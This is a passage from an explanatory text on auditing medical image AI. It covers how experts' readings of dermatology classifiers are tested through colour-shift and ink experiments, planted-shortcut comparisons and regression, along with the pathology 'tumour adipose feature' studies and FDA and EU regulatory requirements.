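Adding specialties produces more hypotheses but doesn't make any of them more likely to be true. It also has diminishing returns, because a fifth clinician will usually contribute less than the first person who knows how the images were collected. An audit team can choose additional experts by listing the steps between the patient and the image file, such as referral, positioning, exposure and image processing, and checking that someone on the team understands each one. It can then ask every expert to propose at least one cause outside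 their own field and one observation that would disprove their preferred explanation.

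## Testing the experts' reading and acting on it

When a dermatologist notes that the malignant image in a counterfactual pair is pinker, the auditors can hypothesize that making a photograph pinker raises the device's score. The pair can't confirm this, because the generator may have changed other things along with the tint, so the auditors need to test the hypothesis on real images.

The prediction also has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. "A pink tint lowers this device's score on dermoscopic images" meets that standard, while "the device is sensitive to colour" would fit almost any result. The auditors should write the prediction down before they run any tests.

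### Shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs

DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test for pink tint in the dermatology audit. Their readers had noted pinker background skin in many pairs, and the tint often covered the whole picture, which suggested that it came from lighting or camera settings rather than inflamed skin. Colour is also one of the few attributes that a formula can change precisely.

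The researchers used all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection. They converted each image from the usual red, green and blue values to CIELUV, a colour system that separates lightness from colour. Each pixel then has a lightness L* and two colour coordinates, u* (roughly green to red) and v* (roughly blue to yellow). The researchers added the same offset to every pixel and converted the image back:

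$$(L^*,\; u^*,\; v^*) \;\rightarrow\; (L^*,\; u^* + 20\cos\theta,\; v^* + 20\sin\theta)$$

The angle θ sets the direction of the shift. An angle of 0° makes the image redder, 90° yellower and 270° bluer. The researchers kept the strength fixed at 20, which they chose by eye so that the change was visible but the photograph still looked plausible. They then compared each device's scores for the original and shifted images.

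The scores moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes implied. For example, DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as in the counterfactual pairs. The largest change for any device was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. That would take a lesion's score from 0.60 to 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5, with no change in the lesion itself.

This is good evidence, mainly because the same pink tint counted for melanoma in one device and against it in the other. The readers didn't know which device they were looking at, so their expectations about pink skin can't explain the difference. The generators can't explain it either, since the second experiment didn't use them.

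However, the test is less specific than the readers' notes. It coloured the lesion as well as the skin, so it confirms a response to tint over the whole picture, as DeGrave and colleagues interpret it, but it can't show that the background matters by itself. Changing the tint only outside the lesion's outline would isolate the background's effect. The change in score also doesn't measure harm. For that, the auditors would have to count how many true melanomas drop below the threshold under each tint, which they could do with the same images.

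### Why hair and pigment networks are harder to edit

DeGrave and colleagues say that existing techniques can't reliably change most of the attributes they found. Adding an atypical pigment network to a mole, for instance, also tends to change other features, such as the mole's darkness. If the score rises, any of those changes could be responsible. Even brightness, which seems as simple as tint, gave conflicting results. This kind of test gave a clear result only for colour, out of more than a hundred attributes in the audit's final lists.

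Sometimes investigators can change the patient instead of the image. DeGrave's dissertation describes a test of a skin-cancer system approved for use in Europe. The investigators compared the system's output before and after they marked the patient's skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink, and found that the system relied partly on the ink. This method avoids the traces that editing software can leave in an image. It would also work for lamps, rulers and, if the patient agrees to be shaved, hair, but not for a pigment network.

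When auditors have to edit the picture, they need a sham edit for comparison. Software that removes hair fills the gaps with invented skin, and the classifier may react to the filling. The auditors can run the same software on hairless skin, replacing strips of the same shape. If the score changes by 0.10 after hair removal and by 0.08 after the sham edit, the hair accounts for very little of the change. The COVID-19 researchers swapped random patches for the same purpose.

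### Comparing the device with models trained on a planted shortcut

Suppose a pink tint raises a device's average score by 0.08. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without something to compare it with. Auditors can get a comparison by training two models of their own on the same photographs. For the first, they tint the melanomas and leave the benign lesions alone, so the tint predicts the label. For the second, they tint a random half of all the images, so the tint predicts nothing. They then tint a new set of photographs and run all three models. The numbers here are invented:

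| Model | Average change in score when the auditors add the tint |
|---|---|
| Trained with tinted melanomas | +0.35 |
| Trained with tint at random | +0.01 |
| Audited device | +0.08 |

The device responds to the tint much more than a model trained on images where the tint doesn't help predict the label, but much less than a model trained on images where it is a reliable predictor. The auditors should train several models of each kind, because two training runs on the same data can give somewhat different results.

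Running the first model on the edited images also helps check the edit. If its answers hardly change, either the edit is faulty or the model never learned the shortcut. To guard against the second possibility, Adebayo and colleagues checked that each model's answers switched when they added the mark.

Most real shortcuts are subtler than one that appears in every melanoma, so tinting 60% of the melanomas and 40% of the benign lesions would be more realistic. If nobody can edit an attribute, such as a pigment network, the auditors can plant the shortcut by choosing training photographs in which most of the melanomas have the attribute and most of the benign lesions don't.

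### Measuring the feature in unaltered images

If editing is impossible, the auditors can measure the attribute in real photographs and check whether the score follows it. For hair, readers who don't know the scores might estimate the share of skin that hair covers in each of 1,000 photographs. A regression then relates that share, h, to the device's score, while allowing for the darkness of the lesion, d:

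$$\text{score}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h_i + \beta_2 d_i + \text{error}_i$$

If β₁ is −0.2, a photograph with hair over all the skin scores 0.2 lower, on average, than a hairless one with an equally dark lesion.

The regression is weaker evidence than an edit because hairy skin is more common on men and on some parts of the body, and the device could be using anything that varies with sex or body part. The regression can adjust only for differences that someone measured.

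It's also easy to have the regression predict the wrong variable. DeGrave's dissertation describes a study that tried to explain how networks tell men's retinas from women's. The researchers designed visual features by hand and used regression to find which ones separated the sexes. They found a few, but DeGrave points out that it remains unclear whether the networks use the same ones. To test a reading of a network, the regression has to predict the network's output, not the patient's sex.

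The simplest way to test an expert's reading is to compare a classifier's results across subgroups of patients. Investigators used this method to discover that pneumothorax classifiers relied on chest drains. If a classifier finds the condition mostly in patients who already have a drain, it is of little use for patients whose doctors haven't noticed it yet. The comparison should match patients on the size of the pneumothorax, since large ones are easier to see and more likely to need a drain.

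### Retraining without the feature

Developers can retrain a classifier to test why it depends on a feature. Roxana Daneshjou guessed that a training set might contain many melanomas on hairy skin. A developer could count the hairy photographs in each class, select a training set in which hair is equally common in both, retrain the classifier with the same settings and repeat the hair test. If the effect disappears, the imbalance was probably the cause. If it remains, hair may be a proxy for something else, such as the lesion's location on the body.

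The developer would also need to retrain on a random selection of the same size. Otherwise, they might credit the balancing with an effect that any retraining would have had.

Outsiders can rarely do this because it requires the training images. For the two phone apps in the dermatology audit, nobody outside the companies knows which images the apps were trained on.

### A tumour feature that pathologists learned from a model

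The tests described so far are of the model. People who weren't there when the experts came up with a description also have to be able to use it, and the best-documented attempt to check this comes from colorectal cancer research.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, used 3,652 cases to develop a model that predicts from microscope slides whether patients will die of colorectal cancer. They trained it on patients' outcomes without specifying which tissue features it should use. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 on a further set of 1,239 cases and 0.69 on another set of 738.

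Known factors, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores. The researchers therefore used a second network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by visual similarity, and measured how much of each patient's slides belonged to each group. The 200 groups together explained 73% of the variation in one set and 80% in the other. Ten of them explained 57% and 61%, and three pathologists described sample patches from those ten.

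One group of patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group. These patches showed small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature (TAF). On its own, the amount of TAF on a patient's slides predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, nearly as well as the whole model.

The pathologists described another of the ten groups as out-of-focus regions with mostly low-grade tumour. Its average risk score was −0.86, among the lowest. This may be harmless, since low-grade tumours have a better outlook. But blur itself doesn't indicate a better outlook, so an auditor would want to blur some sharp patches and see whether the score falls.

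To test whether people could recognise TAF, Wulczyn and colleagues showed two pathologists and three non-pathologists 200 patches, half of which contained the feature. The pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches and the non-pathologists on 90.0% to 95.5%, so the task evidently didn't require specialist training.

Recognising a small patch is easier than judging a whole case. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether pathologists could judge whole cases, using slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches and practised together on archived cases. Each then examined all the slides alone under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and recorded whether TAF was absent, in one place, in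 several places or widespread.

The two readers chose the same one of the four categories in 72% of cases. In 90% of cases they agreed on whether TAF was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with published kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for a standard sign, tumour invasion of blood and lymph vessels, on routinely stained slides. The comparison may favour TAF, because its two readers had just agreed on how to score it.

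After the pathologists had settled their disagreements, 63 patients had widespread TAF. Six years later, 40 of those 63 had died (63%), compared with 71 of the other 195 (36%). The study expresses the difference as hazard ratios, adjusted for cancer stage. A ratio of 1.87 means that patients died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without TAF. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Extent of TAF, compared with none | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
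|---|---|---|
| One place | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues say the association depends on the quantity of TAF, but the pattern in the table looks more like a threshold, with no sign of extra risk until TAF is widespread. Their main planned analysis combined the "several places" and "widespread" groups and found a ratio of 1.55 (1.07–2.25) for death from any cause and 1.86 (0.95–3.62) for death from the cancer. The second result rests on only 36 deaths and could be due to chance.

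### Close to fat, or touching it?

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) presents this as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature was not entirely new, because pathologists in Germany had independently noticed that patients did worse when tumour cells touched fat cells, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between.

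The two teams later compared their findings. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 TAF patches and found direct contact between tumour and fat in 66.9% of them, including all 25 of the most typical ones. In many of the other TAF patches, a little tissue separated the tumour from nearby fat. They found no direct contact in any of the 125 patches without TAF.

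They also looked at 138 tumours from a public American collection that had no direct contact with fat. About a third had TAF, and those patients did not do significantly worse than the others. With only about 45 such patients, this result is not conclusive, but it suggests that direct contact is what matters and that "tumour cells close to fat" was slightly too broad. People learned the description easily and applied it consistently, yet it may still have included the wrong cases. The same could be true of a description from an audit, such as "darker background skin".

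Later evidence has supported the narrower definition. A meta-analysis by Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined seven groups of patients (5,932 people) and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 (1.55–2.01) for death from the cancer. Reported kappas ranged from 0.77 to 0.917. All the studies were retrospective and several were the researchers' own, so an independent prospective study would be useful.

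None of this proves that Wulczyn and colleagues' model uses contact with fat. Survival data are evidence about the disease, and a model could predict survival from something that accompanies the contact. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* comes closer by relating tissue features to a model's output in more than 4,000 patients. Tumours that touched fat were more common in the group the model rated high-risk. So were poorly differentiated tumours and tumours that shed small clusters of cells at their edge, and these features may well occur together. A more direct test would be to replace the fat beside a tumour with other tissue in the image and run the model again.

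### Repairs, restrictions and warnings

A confirmed dependence isn't always a fault. All five dermatology devices respond to dark pigment, and so do dermatologists. So before anyone changes a device, clinicians have to judge whether the dependence is acceptable, and engineers have to measure how many patients it affects.

Pink tint is an easy case, since no dermatologist would defend using it. The developer could collect more photographs under different lamps and with different cameras, making sure that each setting includes both melanomas and benign lesions. It would take less work to add random tints to the existing images during training, or to correct the colour before the photograph reaches the classifier, much as a camera's white balance does. But both of these easier repairs can go too far. Strong random tints, for example, could also teach the classifier to ignore redness or a blue-white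 veil, which dermatologists want it to use.

After the repair, the developer should repeat the colour test and check accuracy again for each group of patients. Another round of expert reading is also worthwhile, because the repaired classifier may rely on a different shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues suggest doing this kind of debugging before testing a device in more expensive trials at several hospitals.

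Restricting a device's use can be quicker than retraining it. For example, ModelDerm's reversed response to dark pigment appeared only in dermoscopic images, so refusing those images would avoid it immediately. Software can enforce such a limit by rejecting any photograph whose colours fall outside the range the developer has tested.

Warnings are the weakest option. A warning like "Results may vary with lighting" gives the user nothing to act on, and most people can't tell by eye whether a photograph is slightly too pink. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps that exposed a model's bias did little to stop it from misleading clinicians. A warning is more useful if it includes an action, such as retaking the photograph in daylight.

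### Who can test a marketed device

Training a generator requires the network's weights, which several developers refused to share with the dermatology auditors. Testing the experts' reading requires much less access. The colour-shift experiment needs only a way to submit images and see the scores, and the ink test needs only the device, a pen and a consenting patient. Outside researchers could therefore look for suspicious attributes in a similar model whose weights they have, then test those attributes on the device itself.

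Some devices make even this difficult. An app may accept only photographs from its own camera, or show "low risk" or "high risk" instead of a score. Small effects are hard to detect from labels alone. If a tint lowers every score by 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5, only lesions that scored between 0.50 and 0.55 will change label. If 3% of lesions fall in that range, 1,000 photographs will produce about 30 changes.

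Hospitals are better placed than researchers to run these tests, because they hold patients' images and can make access for testing a condition of buying the device. Developers can run every test described here but may not want to publish the results. Regulators could ask them for the results, or for the model's weights in confidence.

Any finding also applies to only one version of the device. On 18 August 2025, the FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer states how it plans to change an AI device and how it will assess the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the device, the manufacturer can make the updates covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. Such plans could speed up repairs, but an update could also make an audit out of date without the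 auditors noticing.

Rerunning the colour test on a stored set of images takes little work, so a manufacturer could write it into the plan, with a limit on how much any tint may change the average score. Having dermatologists read hundreds of new counterfactual pairs after every update would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the automatic tests each time and call the dermatologists back if a result changes.

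### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's most relevant document, proposed in January 2025 and still a draft, gives guidance on managing AI-enabled devices from design to use. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI enabled medical devices*, it recommends that manufacturers document the device, its validation and its risks in their marketing submission, and that the labelling clearly explain what the AI does, its limits and how to use it.

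MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, has said the centre plans to issue a final version. The FDA has put it on the "B-list" of its planned documents, which is for guidance the agency will publish if resources allow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which had just begun.

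Even final guidance will not be binding. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. Manufacturers still have good reason to follow them, because the FDA decides on their applications.

In one setting, the FDA does consider whether clinicians can understand an AI's reasoning. Software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the agency updated its guidance on these in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), the FDA's assessment of AI still focuses on whether the health professional can understand the basis of the recommendation. But another condition, set out in Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), excludes software that analyses medical images,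 so image classifiers can't use the exemption, however well their outputs are explained.

A newer initiative doesn't fill the gap. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations. The paper also concerns devices whose own output or function depends on generative AI, which doesn't include a mole classifier just because auditors use a generator to study it.

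### What EU law asks for

Two EU laws apply to these devices. One, the Medical Device Regulation, has applied since May 2021 and requires a device's instructions to state its intended purpose, performance, limitations and remaining risks. The regulation covers software but has no specific rule about explaining an AI's output.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for professional users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. In the Act's original text, medical devices that rely on AI count as high-risk if they need approval from an outside body, but these duties did not yet apply to medical devices in early October 2026. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual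 decisions, but only for a separate list of uses that leaves out most diagnostic devices.

A manufacturer could probably satisfy much of Article 13 with good instructions and a heat map, even if nobody had checked that the heat map was faithful to the model. Neither the EU laws nor the FDA's guidance requires clinicians to interpret a device's explanations, or anyone to test the clinicians' interpretations against the model.

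DeGrave and colleagues recommend that regulators check whether the images used to evaluate a device resemble those it will process in practice, and compare its performance across cameras, lighting conditions and skin tones. A regulator could start these checks without model weights or image generators, and an audit interpreted by experts would help it decide which comparisons to run first.
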